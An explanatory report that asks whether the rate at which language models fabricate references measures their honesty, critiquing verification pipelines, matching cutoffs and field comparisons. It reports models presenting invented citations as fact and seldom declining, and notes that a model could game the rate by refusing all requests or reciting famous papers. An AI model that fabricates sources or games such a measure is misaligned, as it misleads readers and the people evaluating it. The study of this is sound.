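# Reference fabrication rates as a measure of honesty in language models

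## What is a fabricated reference, and why might it measure honesty?

A fabricated reference is a citation that matches no existing work. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce one when a person asks them for sources, and it usually looks like any other citation. For example, in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for existing references on computer science topics. One title it gave was "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing". A web search for this title found nothing, but it closely resembles two real titles, "Access Control in Cloud Computing" and "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control for Grid Computing", which together contain all its words. The researchers called invented titles of this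 kind mashups.

Fabricated references cause problems in practice. In 2023 a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers for filing a brief that cited fictitious cases from ChatGPT. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) has since reported thousands of fabricated references in published biomedical papers, though paper mills and misconduct produce such references as well as language models.

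Fabricated references also interest researchers because a program can check references against a database and count the invented ones in bulk. The fabrication rate is the share of references, or in some studies of whole responses, that turn out to be fabricated. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models without web search and found rates ranging from 10.2% of responses for one model to 98.4% for another. Some researchers treat invented references as evidence of a broader failure of honesty. How well the rate supports that conclusion depends first on how models come to produce such references.

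### How a model produces a citation from memory

A language model generates text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, and the program picks one of the likely ones. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until its predictions come close to what people wrote. This process does not store papers as separate records. A model without a search tool or supplied documents therefore writes a citation from memory, generating the surnames, year, title, journal and identifier piece by piece.

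A famous paper's citation appears many times in the training text in nearly the same words, so the most likely continuation at each step is the correct one. For an obscure paper, the model has much less to go on, but it still knows what citations look like. Citations follow rigid templates, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out, and models imitate those templates easily. The model therefore fills each field with the kind of thing that usually goes there, and the fields look right individually but together match no real paper. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the typical results: a respectable journal or conference with a title it never published, surnames of researchers in the right field who never wrote a paper together, a well-formed DOI (the permanent code that publishers assign to an article) that leads nowhere, or a near-paraphrase of a real title.

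Citations are also unusually easy to ruin. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, observe that substituting a synonym does little harm in ordinary prose, but in a title it prevents a reader from finding the work. They doubt that word prediction fully explains fabricated citations, because they would then expect every citation to be wrong, and most of those they collected from GPT-4 were real. This conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because prediction reproduces a string word for word if the training text repeats it often enough. Prediction alone should therefore yield roughly this kind of mixture of real and invented references.

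### Fabrication, metadata errors and lack of support

Topaz, Roguin and colleagues write in *The Lancet* that anyone who gives a reference implies that the source exists and supports the claim. A reference is fabricated if the source does not exist. References to real sources can have two other faults. The source may not support the claim, even if every detail of the citation is correct, or the citation may contain a metadata error, which is a wrong author, year, venue or identifier.

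In the test of 26 models, one gave the exact title of a published study on cardiovascular adipose tissue with an index number that belongs to a paper on orthodontics. More commonly, models gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues found that the author list was correct in only about half of the references whose title and identifier led to the same real paper.

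The line between a metadata error and a fabrication is partly a matter of convention. For example, a reference might have a real title but entirely made-up authors. Walters and Wilder accepted a work as real only if both the title and authors at least nearly matched, so they would count this reference as fabricated. The 26-model study matched titles and identifiers, so the same reference could count as verifiable there, with an error recorded in its author list. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which sorts 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a category for citations that mix real and false details and counts them all as fabrications.

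The narrow definition counts a reference as fabricated only if no such work exists. It is the easiest to apply consistently, but it discards some evidence about honesty. A model that gets the first author right and makes up the other five has also presented invented information as fact, when it could have written "et al."

Lack of support is much harder to count, because someone has to read the source and judge whether it supports the claim. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues did not test for it, noting that several papers may validly support the same passage and that the judgement takes expertise. The fault appears to be common. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) cites an older benchmark, ALCE, on which even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with the sources they cited. A model could therefore have a fabrication rate of zero and still mislead its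 readers about what the literature shows.

### Accuracy and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthful systems, which make only true statements, from honest systems, which make only statements they believe. By this definition, whether an invented reference is dishonest depends on whether the model believes it. Accuracy, meaning how often a model's statements are true, depends only on the statements and the world. Honesty is much harder to check because it also depends on what goes on inside the system.

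In a call for research proposals, Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system makes an honest error if it outputs "the Earth is flat", but it produces a dishonest truth if it outputs "the Earth is round" because that answer does better on science quizzes.

Scholars were citing nonexistent works long before there were language models, and they often copied citations from one another without opening the original. If a model's training text contained a much-copied citation of a nonexistent work, the model could, in principle, repeat it as an honest error. A model could also make up a likely title, with no information about any such paper, and happen to match a real one.

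Neither seems to happen much. Agrawal and colleagues found lucky hits to be quite rare. As for copied phantoms, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues gave their models 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, with the reference removed. The models rarely reproduced the published fabrication. When they invented something, it was generally something new, with only 0.1% overlap in identifiers. (Some of the published fabrications may have been too recent to be in the training text, so this is suggestive rather than decisive.)

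In the common case, then, a model has little or no record of a suitable paper and produces a reference anyway. The definition of honesty is hard to apply here because it depends on what the model believes, and Evans concedes that it can be unclear what it means for a language model to believe a statement. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, might correctly predict that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no", but it is unclear whether the model itself knows that the answer is yes.

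Researchers often ask whether the training text contains any basis for a statement, because this is easier to study than whether the model believes it. Agrawal and colleagues call this groundedness and distinguish it from correctness. The idea that people use only 10% of their brains is grounded, since plenty of text repeats it, but it is false. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinction in *HalluLens*, a benchmark for hallucination (the usual word for made-up output). They do not count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the training text. Groundedness is a useful but imprecise substitute for belief, because a model may retain nothing of a paper that appeared once in its training text. If it then produces the paper's title, the title is grounded even though the model is guessing.

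A wider definition of honesty helps somewhat, and it is the one that matters for references. Under this definition, an honest model states what it believes and does not claim knowledge it lacks. A model that knows very little can still meet this standard, because it can always abstain, either by declining to give a reference or by warning that it cannot give one reliably. Of the 26 models in the biomedical test, only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined a substantial share of requests. The others nearly always supplied something.

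However, a low fabrication rate does not necessarily reflect honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduces a test of whether models' statements match their beliefs. It argues that developers often mistake tests of accuracy for tests of honesty, which makes more capable models look more honest merely because they are more accurate. The fabrication rate has the same problem, because a model that has memorised more of the literature will invent fewer references even if it is no more likely to admit when it cannot recall one.

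### References as the fruit fly of hallucination research

Agrawal and colleagues proposed that invented references could serve as a model organism for studying hallucination, as the fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, did for heredity. Biologists chose the fly because it breeds fast and is cheap to keep, and much of what they learned from it also held for other animals. Invented references would likewise be convenient to study and, with luck, informative about harder cases.

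Their argument depends on three features of titles. A title stays fixed once the work is out. It is also public, because publishers want people to find what they publish, so nearly every title that could have been in a model's training data also turns up in a web search. And it is usually specific enough that the same string of words does not occur elsewhere by accident. If a search for the title in quotation marks returns nothing, the model probably made it up. Agrawal and colleagues labelled titles this way using Bing, at a cost of $75 for 3,000 queries. When four computer scientists checked 100 of the labels by hand, each agreed with at least 99.

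Most claims have none of these properties. A claim about the causes of a war or the side effects of a drug can be worded in many ways, some true and some slightly false, so searching for the exact words wouldn't settle whether it is true. Checking whether a model had any basis for the claim would require the training text, which developers seldom release. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that even that might not be enough.

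However, the features that make titles easy to check also make them unlike most other claims. GPT-4 produced the title "Language Models and their Applications to Information Retrieval", and the closest match the researchers found by hand was "Language models for information retrieval". The output is correct as a claim that somebody has written about the use of language models in information retrieval, but it is a fabricated reference. In most conversation, such a near miss would pass as a fair paraphrase, so the count may partly reflect weak verbatim recall that does little harm elsewhere. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination is not entirely black and white, and they present the extension to other kinds of claim as a hope and a topic for future work.

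They also proposed a system for studying hallucination. Using the fabrication rate to score honesty is a further step.

There is some reason to treat fabricated references as a sign of dishonesty. People normally give a full citation, with authors, year and page numbers, only after seeing the work, so readers take it as a sign of knowledge. An honest answer is always possible and takes only one sentence. Researchers can also include questions that knowledge doesn't help to answer. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) includes questions for which no correct citation exists, so the only honest response is to give none. There are also signs that models have some ability to distinguish invented references from real ones, since those that Agrawal and colleagues tested often named inconsistent authors for an invented title when asked about it several times.

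However, a model may just be completing a familiar pattern, with no internal signal that the information is missing. In that case, an invented reference shows a lack of knowledge or self-knowledge, and calling it dishonest would be a mistake.

For the fabrication rate to work as a measure of honesty, checking references must be both easy and accurate. Searching a database is easy, but we also need to know how often a program flags real works as fabricated because the databases lack them, or accepts invented works because they resemble real ones.

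The fabrication rate must also be a valid measure of honesty. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. A high rate could mean that a model readily claims knowledge it lacks, or mostly that it has a poor memory for titles. We also need to know whether a model that is honest about references tends to be honest about claims that nobody can look up.

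Finally, the measure has to resist gaming. Bang and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it. A model that refuses every request for a source has a fabrication rate of zero, and so does one that cites the same ten famous papers whatever the question. If developers trained their models to lower the rate, the models might get better at this test without becoming more honest.

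## How is a fabrication rate measured, and how often is the verdict wrong?

To measure a fabrication rate, researchers ask a model for references, extract each one from the answer, search for it in databases of published work, and label it real or fabricated. A program called a verification pipeline usually does every step after the first. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) ran one of the largest such tests, with 69,557 citations from ten models. The pipeline labelled 41.7% of them hallucinated, but Naser's spot checks imply that only about 17% were fabricated. One setting in the pipeline causes most of this gap.

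### From prompt to label

Naser chose 101 research topics from structural engineering, AI and language processing, biomedicine, and climate and environmental science. Naser asked each model for the most important papers on each topic and, in a separate prompt, for recent advances, and ran every prompt three times. The instructions told the model to cite only papers it was confident exist, but also to list at least eight. A model that is confident of only three papers can't follow both instructions. Requiring a minimum number of papers discourages models from abstaining, so the fabrication rate depends partly on which instruction a model follows.

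As a control, Naser asked the models to explain the same topics without citing any papers or authors. None of the 3,030 answers contained a citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations, rather than any tendency within the models, cause fabrication, but the result mainly shows that the models followed the instruction not to cite.

In another task, the models picked five papers from a list that Naser supplied. These picks probably count towards the 69,557 citations. Naser reports fabrication rates of 74.1% for the prompts about recent advances and 55.0% for the prompts about important papers. The pooled rate of 41.7% is lower than both, so the total must include other citations. If it includes the picks from the list, the rate for citations from memory alone is higher than the pooled rate, both before and after any correction.

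The next step is extraction. Naser's program looks for text shaped like a reference, such as a surname followed by a year, and splits it into authors, title, venue, year and DOI. If it mistakes part of the journal's name for the title, a real paper may fail to match. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, show how common such problems can be. They checked 111 million references in scientific papers, and at first 4.9% matched nothing. Removing references to non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again, more carefully, cut it to 1.54%. About two-thirds of the initial failures therefore had ordinary explanations. (Extraction should be easier in Naser's test, because the prompts specified which details to give.)

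The program then searches for each citation in Crossref (a registry where publishers record DOIs), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research) and Semantic Scholar (a search engine for papers). This took a median of 1.2 seconds per citation, so checking all 69,557 one at a time would take about a day. The Bing searches that Agrawal and colleagues used cost 2.5 cents each.

A search usually returns something, so the program has to decide whether the result is the work that the model cited. Naser's program gives each candidate a score out of 100:

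score = 100 × (0.6 × title + 0.2 × authors + 0.2 × year)

Each component runs from 0 to 1. The title component is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. The author component measures how much the surnames overlap, and the year component measures whether the years agree. A citation that scores at least 80 in any of the databases is a "confirmed" match, a score from 65 to 79 is "probable", and anything lower is "hallucinated".

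### How close a match has to be

Suppose a model changes one word in a seven-word title but gets the authors and year right. The two titles contain eight different words between them and share six, so the title component is 0.75. The citation scores 85 (45 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year) and passes as real.

Shorter titles can pass too. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, gives the example of "Attention Is All You Want", an altered version of the real title "Attention Is All You Need". With the right authors and year, the altered title scores exactly 80 and counts as confirmed. That may be reasonable, since a reader could easily find the intended paper. But researchers often publish several papers with similar titles in the same year, and the rule would also accept an invented title that resembled one of them.

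The scoring can also reject real works. A citation with an exact title but the wrong authors and year scores 60, so it counts as fabricated even though anyone could find the paper by searching for its title. If the year is right, the score rises to 80 and the citation passes, even if every author is invented.

The pipeline can also mislabel a real paper when a citation omits the subtitle. The full title of Naser's paper has 22 different words, and only seven of them come before the colon. If the database holds the full title, a citation with the short title and the correct author and year would score 59, which the pipeline's rule would classify as a hallucination.

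Other matching methods use different cutoffs. In their test of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues compared titles character by character and required a similarity of at least 0.90. "Attention Is All You Want" would score 0.88 against "Attention Is All You Need", so it would not count as a match.

The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* compares titles using the token-set ratio, which, as usually implemented, gives a perfect score if one title contains every word of the other. Omitting a subtitle therefore doesn't lower the score, but the invented title "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" would also match the real "Access Control in Cloud Computing" perfectly.

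Even human checkers need a rule for titles that are nearly correct. The experts who checked labels for Agrawal and colleagues agreed beforehand to count a title without its subtitle as hallucinated, but one missing only the word "an" as real. A search for the shortened title in quotation marks could still find the full one, and the researchers acknowledge that such partial titles are hard to classify. Two careful teams with different rules could therefore get different fabrication rates from the same answers.

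### How much the cutoff matters

In the main results, Naser counts only confirmed matches as real, which leaves 29,028 citations (41.7%) classed as hallucinated. If probable matches also count as real, the number falls to 12,089 (17.4%).

To see which figure is closer to the truth, we can use the spot checks. Naser took 75 citations from each group and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for them. Applying the results to the whole of each group gives the following estimates:

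| Score | Label | Citations | Real, out of 75 checked | Estimated number fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | Confirmed | 40,529 | 75 | 0 |
| 65 to 79 | Probable | 16,939 | 71 | 900 |
| Below 65 | Hallucinated | 12,089 | 8 | 10,800 |
| All | | 69,557 | | 11,700 (17%) |

The lower cutoff comes close to this estimate because its errors nearly cancel out. It rejects about 1,300 real works and accepts about 900 fabricated ones.

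The samples are small, so the estimate could easily be off by two percentage points in either direction. It could also be too low because finding no fabrications among 75 confirmed matches is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%, which would add another two points or so. On the other hand, GPT-4.1-mini could answer "plausible but unverifiable", and some of the 67 citations that the table treats as fabricated may have received that verdict. The estimate also depends on how well GPT-4.1-mini searches and judges, and Naser did not compare its results with human checks.

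The strict rates overstate fabrication. About a tenth of the hallucinated group turned out to be real, and the strict cutoff adds almost 17,000 probable matches, about 95% of which seem to be real. In total, roughly 60% of the citations that count as hallucinated under the strict rule appear to refer to real works. Naser calls the strict rates conservative because of the real works in the hallucinated group, but a conservative estimate of a problem ordinarily means one that probably understates it. Naser elsewhere describes the rates as "conservative upper bounds", and only "upper bounds" is accurate.

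The cutoff also affects comparisons between models. Rates run from 11.4% to 56.8% under the strict rule and from 9.3% to 23.8% under the looser one. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.758, where 1 would mean an identical order. GPT-5-nano falls from second place to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to tenth, while Llama 4 Maverick rises from fourth to second. The paper's table contradicts Naser's statement that the top three and bottom two models stay the same under both rules.

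The error also affects other findings. Naser sorted the hallucinated citations by how closely they resembled real works, found that 58.3% were probable matches, and concluded that models mostly distort real references rather than invent them. But if 95% of the probable matches are real, much of the apparent distortion comes from the matching program.

Naser also trained a classifier to recognise hallucinated citations from their text alone. It predicts the pipeline's labels fairly well, and one of its main clues is that citations labelled as hallucinated list fewer authors. But most of the pipeline's "hallucinated" labels are probably wrong, so the classifier may largely have learned which citations the pipeline fails to match. A short author list could itself lower the matching score.

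### Confidence intervals

Researchers usually report a rate with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how much the rate might vary by chance. Citations from the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt on an obscure topic is likely to produce many fabrications. To allow for this, Topaz and colleagues drew 69 passages at random from their 69 test passages, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the rate from all the answers to the passages drawn. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

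Their overall fabrication rate was 55.4%, with an interval from 50.2% to 60.5%. Treating all 24,518 answers as independent would have given an interval of roughly 54.8% to 56.0%, which is far too narrow. Naser's intervals are about as narrow as we would expect if Naser treated every citation as independent.

Even a well-constructed interval of this kind doesn't account for errors in the labels. Naser reports a fabrication rate of 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with an interval from 44.2% to 46.4%, but the rate is 16.7% with the lower cutoff.

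### Correcting for the checker's errors

The standard correction for label errors is the one epidemiologists use when a medical test sometimes gives the wrong result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for studies in which a language model grades answers, and it works equally well for a verification pipeline.

Suppose a pipeline flags a share *d* of fabricated references (its detection rate) and a share *f* of real ones (its false-positive rate). If the true fabrication rate is *t*, the measured rate *m* will be:

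m = d × t + f × (1 − t)

The first part counts the fabrications that the pipeline catches, and the second counts its false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction by solving an equivalent equation for the true rate:

t = (m − f) / (d − f)

The spot checks suggest that, at Naser's strict cutoff, the pipeline flags essentially every fabrication and about 30% of real citations. The corrected rate is (0.417 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 17%, as in the table.

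The correction works badly if the checker is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. One checker that Kim and colleagues tested flagged 91% of fabricated references but also 70% of real ones. With that checker, a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate would become an error of almost five points in the corrected rate.

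Using one correction for every model is also risky, because a model that tends to drop subtitles will trigger more false alarms than one that reproduces titles in full. Naser's 225 checks come to fewer than eight per model in each group, which is too few to correct the models separately. Researchers would need to check up to 400 citations to estimate the share of real works in a group to within about five percentage points. That is feasible for a few models, but it makes the measure more laborious than the automatic part alone.

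False alarms matter more as models fabricate less. Suppose a model fabricates 2% of its references, and the pipeline catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. The measured rate will be about 7%, and most of the flagged references will be real.

### Unresolved citations and manual review

Researchers can label uncertain citations "unresolved" rather than classify every citation as existing or fabricated. The pipeline in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* scores matches much as Naser's does, with a small weight for the venue. It labels a citation "existing" at 0.85 or above, "fabricated" below 0.60, and "unresolved" in between. Across the four models and five kinds of prompt, 36% to 61% of citations were unresolved.

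The researchers then checked 100 citations by hand and agreed with the pipeline on 75. The existing and fabricated labels were mostly right, but of the 35 citations labelled unresolved, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and 15 stayed unresolved even after a manual search. Under the basic prompt, the pipeline labelled 15.7% of Claude Sonnet's citations as fabricated and 46.2% as unresolved. If those unresolved citations split as they did in the sample, the fabrication rate rises to about 37%.

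This is the opposite of Naser's result, in which 71 of 75 citations in the middle group were real. The models, prompts and matching rules differ, so the two middle groups may contain different kinds of citations. But the checkers also differ, because people searched in one study and GPT-4.1-mini in the other. A hand check of Naser's sample would be useful, since the 17% estimate depends heavily on that sample. Until then, researchers shouldn't assume that uncertain matches are mostly real or mostly invented.

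Topaz and colleagues manually reviewed every candidate match in their test. This guards against accepting an invented title because it resembles a real one. It does less to prevent the opposite error, because a real work that never appeared as a candidate would still count as fabricated. The researchers acknowledge that this could happen if the databases lacked the work or the model had heavily reworded its title.

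*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, used automatic checks and manual coding to pick out 464 suspicious references, then searched for each one by hand. The audit counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained verifiably fabricated details. An incomplete reference did not count if its details were correct and the work could be found.

### How well do checking tools perform?

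Several companies and research groups offer ready-made tools for checking references. If these were reliable, researchers would not need to build and validate their own pipelines. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested tools and language models on two sets of references. The first contained 3,586 real references from bibliographic databases and 2,500 false ones that they made by altering real entries. The second contained 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones from actual manuscripts and scholarly records.

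GPTZero, a commercial checker, wrongly flagged 17% of the real references in the first set and 47% in the second. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none in the first set and 48% in the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% in the first and 26% in the second.

Shi and colleagues argue that their altered references are realistic, because GPTZero caught 72% of the false references in both sets. That comparison leaves out the real references, on which GPTZero did much worse in the second set. A tool's results on clean database entries are therefore little evidence of how it will handle references as people write them.

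These errors would badly distort a fabrication rate. About 14% of the references in the second set were faulty, but GPTZero flagged 51%. The researchers' own system, which combines web searches with a separate search of scholarly sources, did much better. It wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 real references and missed 23 of the 467 faulty ones. The researchers also built the test, so their system might perform worse elsewhere.

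The benchmark also defines a false reference broadly. Of its 2,500 altered references, 1,000 have changes only to the author names and 500 only to details such as the year or venue. This report classes these 1,500 as metadata errors in citations of real works, not as fabrications. Kim and colleagues found that the choice of definition can change which checker ranks first.

False alarms are not specific to one benchmark. For *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five freely available tools on 104 hand-checked references. The tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 real references. The tool with the fewest false alarms missed 15 of the 33 problematic references, and the tool that missed only one wrongly flagged 36 real references. The sample came from three documents, and some errors arose in reading PDF files, which is not an issue when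 the references come straight from a model's answer.

Language models without search are also unreliable judges of references. Kim and colleagues asked twelve of them to judge references from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of the real references but caught fewer than half of the false ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 70% of the real ones. Rewording the prompt changed a single model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many of the models also tended to flag papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1's false-positive rate rose from 41% on older papers to 76% on newer ones.

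### Works missing from the databases

Even a perfect matching program can't find a work that its databases lack. Crossref, for example, covers only works with a registered DOI, which excludes many older books. All databases have patchy coverage of grey literature, such as government reports, technical standards and theses. Zhao and colleagues began cleaning their audit data by removing references to non-academic sources, which accounted for more than half of the initial failures.

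The gap is larger for works in other languages. *Beyond openness* (2025) compares OpenAlex with a Chinese database for a set of Chinese journals. OpenAlex contained 1,549,503 works from these journals, about a quarter of the 6,453,244 articles they had published. In general social sciences, it had fewer than 20,000 of 144,000. A check against OpenAlex could therefore count many accurate citations of Chinese research as fabricated.

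Court cases can also be real but missing from the database used to check them. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) checked 27,949 different citations from legal briefs against CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and found no match for 2,854, or about 10%. Most of these were citations to Westlaw or Lexis, which charge for access. A pipeline that labelled every unmatched case as fabricated would be wrong about many cases that subscribers to those services could open.

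Using several databases helps, as long as a work counts as real if any of them has it. Kim and colleagues compared two rules on the same databases. Flagging a reference when any one database lacked it gave a false-positive rate of 73%, while flagging it only when all of them lacked it gave 5%. Some automated checkers in their test wrongly flagged real references because the language model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

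Checking more databases also increases the chance of accepting a work that does not exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) describes a paper that Google Scholar listed even though the researchers could find no such publication. Search engines can pick up such entries from the reference lists of other papers, so a fabricated reference may look real once enough people have copied it.

Researchers disagree about whether citations in other papers are enough to show that a work exists. Zhao and colleagues accept a work if Google Scholar shows that several papers have consistently cited the same title, which helps avoid counting obscure but genuine works as fabricated. Shi and colleagues instruct their system to reject a reference if the only evidence for it is another paper's bibliography. This helps catch fabrications copied from one paper to another, but it will exclude some real books and reports.

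For published papers, researchers can estimate the errors without settling every case. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that went unmatched before language models came into wide use, treated it as the ordinary error rate, and counted only the later increase as hallucinated. A model's own answers have no such earlier period, so researchers can instead run a few hundred references they know are real through the same pipeline, choosing them from the same fields and languages as the test and varying their format as models do. The share that the pipeline flags estimates its false-positive rate, which researchers can then use in the correction.

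## How often do models fabricate references, and in which fields?

In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the 26 models fabricated 55.4% of all responses, with individual rates ranging from 10.2% to 98.4%. Studies in other fields have reported rates from 0% to 95%. Much of this variation comes from what the researchers asked the models to cite and how they asked.

### A test of 26 models in biomedicine

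Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published papers in ten areas, including cardiology, oncology and public health, and replaced one reference in each passage with a placeholder. Each model had to supply the missing reference's title, authors, journal, year, and a DOI or PubMed identifier (the paper's number in the main index of biomedical papers) without web search. Eight developers released the models between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers used two versions of the prompt and repeated runs, and collected 24,518 usable responses.

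A response counted as fabricated if its title matched nothing in four indexes of published work. Another 30.9% were verifiable, meaning the title and at least one identifier led to the same real paper. In 12.0%, the title was real but no identifier led to that paper, and in the remaining 1.7% the model declined.

The overall rate applies only to this set of models, which includes both flagship systems and very small ones. Mistral's small model Ministral 3B had the highest rate and never gave a verifiable reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, but it declined about half of the requests. Among the models that nearly always answered, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 13.0%. The five models first released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%, so fabrication was still common in recent models working from memory.

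The choice of passages may have raised all of these rates, because 50 of the 69 were originally published with a fabricated reference. Real sources may be scarce for the points those passages make, which would make them harder than average. The other 19 were published with real references and served as controls, but the main text doesn't give separate rates for the two groups.

Even the verifiable references often had wrong details. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%, even though models could name the first author and write "et al." Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced verifiable references at similar rates (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in only 28.7%. Across all models, 14.9% of responses were correct in every bibliographic field.

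*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), which covers 50 computer science topics, also found that author names were the least accurate part of the references from every model tested. But Walters and Wilder found wrong author names in only 6% of GPT-4's references to real works. Part of this gap may come from Walters and Wilder's definition of fabrication, under which a reference with mostly invented authors could count as fabricated rather than as a real work with wrong names.

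### Comparing rates across studies

In April 2023, Walters and Wilder ran a test that is a common baseline for later work. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews, then searched for every work cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414.

The studies set tasks of different difficulty, so these figures don't show that models have become worse since GPT-4. Walters and Wilder chose topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy, and the models could cite any relevant work. Topaz and colleagues wanted a paper that fitted one particular place in a specialised article, which is much harder to supply from memory.

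Even the same model can have quite different fabrication rates in different studies. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 14% in *GhostCite*, which covers computer science, and 29% in Naser's test at the strict cutoff. GPT-5's rate was 51% in *GhostCite*, while the smaller GPT-5-mini's was only 11% in Naser's test. The best studies for comparing fields are therefore those that give the same models similar prompts in each field.

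### Differences between fields

In Naser's study of four fields, the pipeline at its strict cutoff labelled 26.6% of citations as hallucinated in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser suggests that this order reflects the training text. AI researchers post much of their work on free preprint servers and discuss it in blogs, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers.

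That is plausible, but the size of the gaps is uncertain. The spot checks showed that the strict cutoff wrongly flags about 30% of real citations on average. In language processing and AI, the pipeline flagged fewer than 30% of all citations, so its false-positive rate there must be below average. Some of the difference between fields may therefore reflect how easily the pipeline matches their papers.

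The field rates also seem to mix two tasks, which may explain why the pooled rate (41.7%) is lower than the rates for both recent advances (74.1%) and important papers (55.0%). Naser doesn't explain the difference. With 101 topics, two wordings, three repeats and ten models, Naser would have collected 6,060 answers from memory. The study has 12,120 responses without the controls, so the other 6,060 presumably come from the task in which models picked five papers from a supplied list.

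Those picks would account for about 30,000 of the 69,557 citations. If the two wordings produced similar numbers of citations, the pooled rate is consistent with the pipeline failing to match about one pick in eight. The spot checks suggest that roughly 11,700 citations were fabricated. If all of those came from memory, the corrected rate for citing from memory would be about 30% rather than 17%. The four field rates average about 40%, so they probably include the picks too.

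*GhostCite* provides firmer evidence that fabrication rates vary by field. The researchers asked 13 models for lists of references in 40 subfields of computer science and extracted 331,809 citations, of which about half matched no real title. The average share of unmatched citations ranged from 28.8% in computation and language to 80.2% in digital libraries. The researchers checked 400 of the unmatched citations by hand and agreed with the label for 392, so matching errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

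Rates vary more within computer science than between Naser's four fields, which suggests that they also vary a lot within other broad fields such as biomedicine. DeepSeek, the best model overall, had a fabrication rate of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in miscellaneous computer science. Some results, however, are artifacts of the prompt. Grok 4's rate in AI was 100%, and it stitched together most of its references there from example papers in the prompt.

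*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* found little advantage for computer science. Across four models and five kinds of prompt, its pipeline confirmed 13.2% of references in computer science and software engineering, close to the average of 12.0% for all six fields. Social science had the highest rate, at 18.7%. With 24 questions per field, these differences are only suggestive.

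### Well-known and obscure topics

If models can reproduce only citations that they have seen many times, fabrication should be more common on obscure topics, even within a single field. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) tested this in psychiatry in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three disorders, one a general overview and the other about digital treatments. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its 68 references on major depression, compared with 28% of 60 on binge eating disorder and 29% of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder. The two disorders with higher fabrication rates have also been studied less. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

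Each disorder's rate comes from only two answers, though, and the references within an answer are not independent, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty. The effect of specialisation was also inconsistent. For binge eating disorder, the rate rose from 17% in the general review to 46% in the specialised one, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%.

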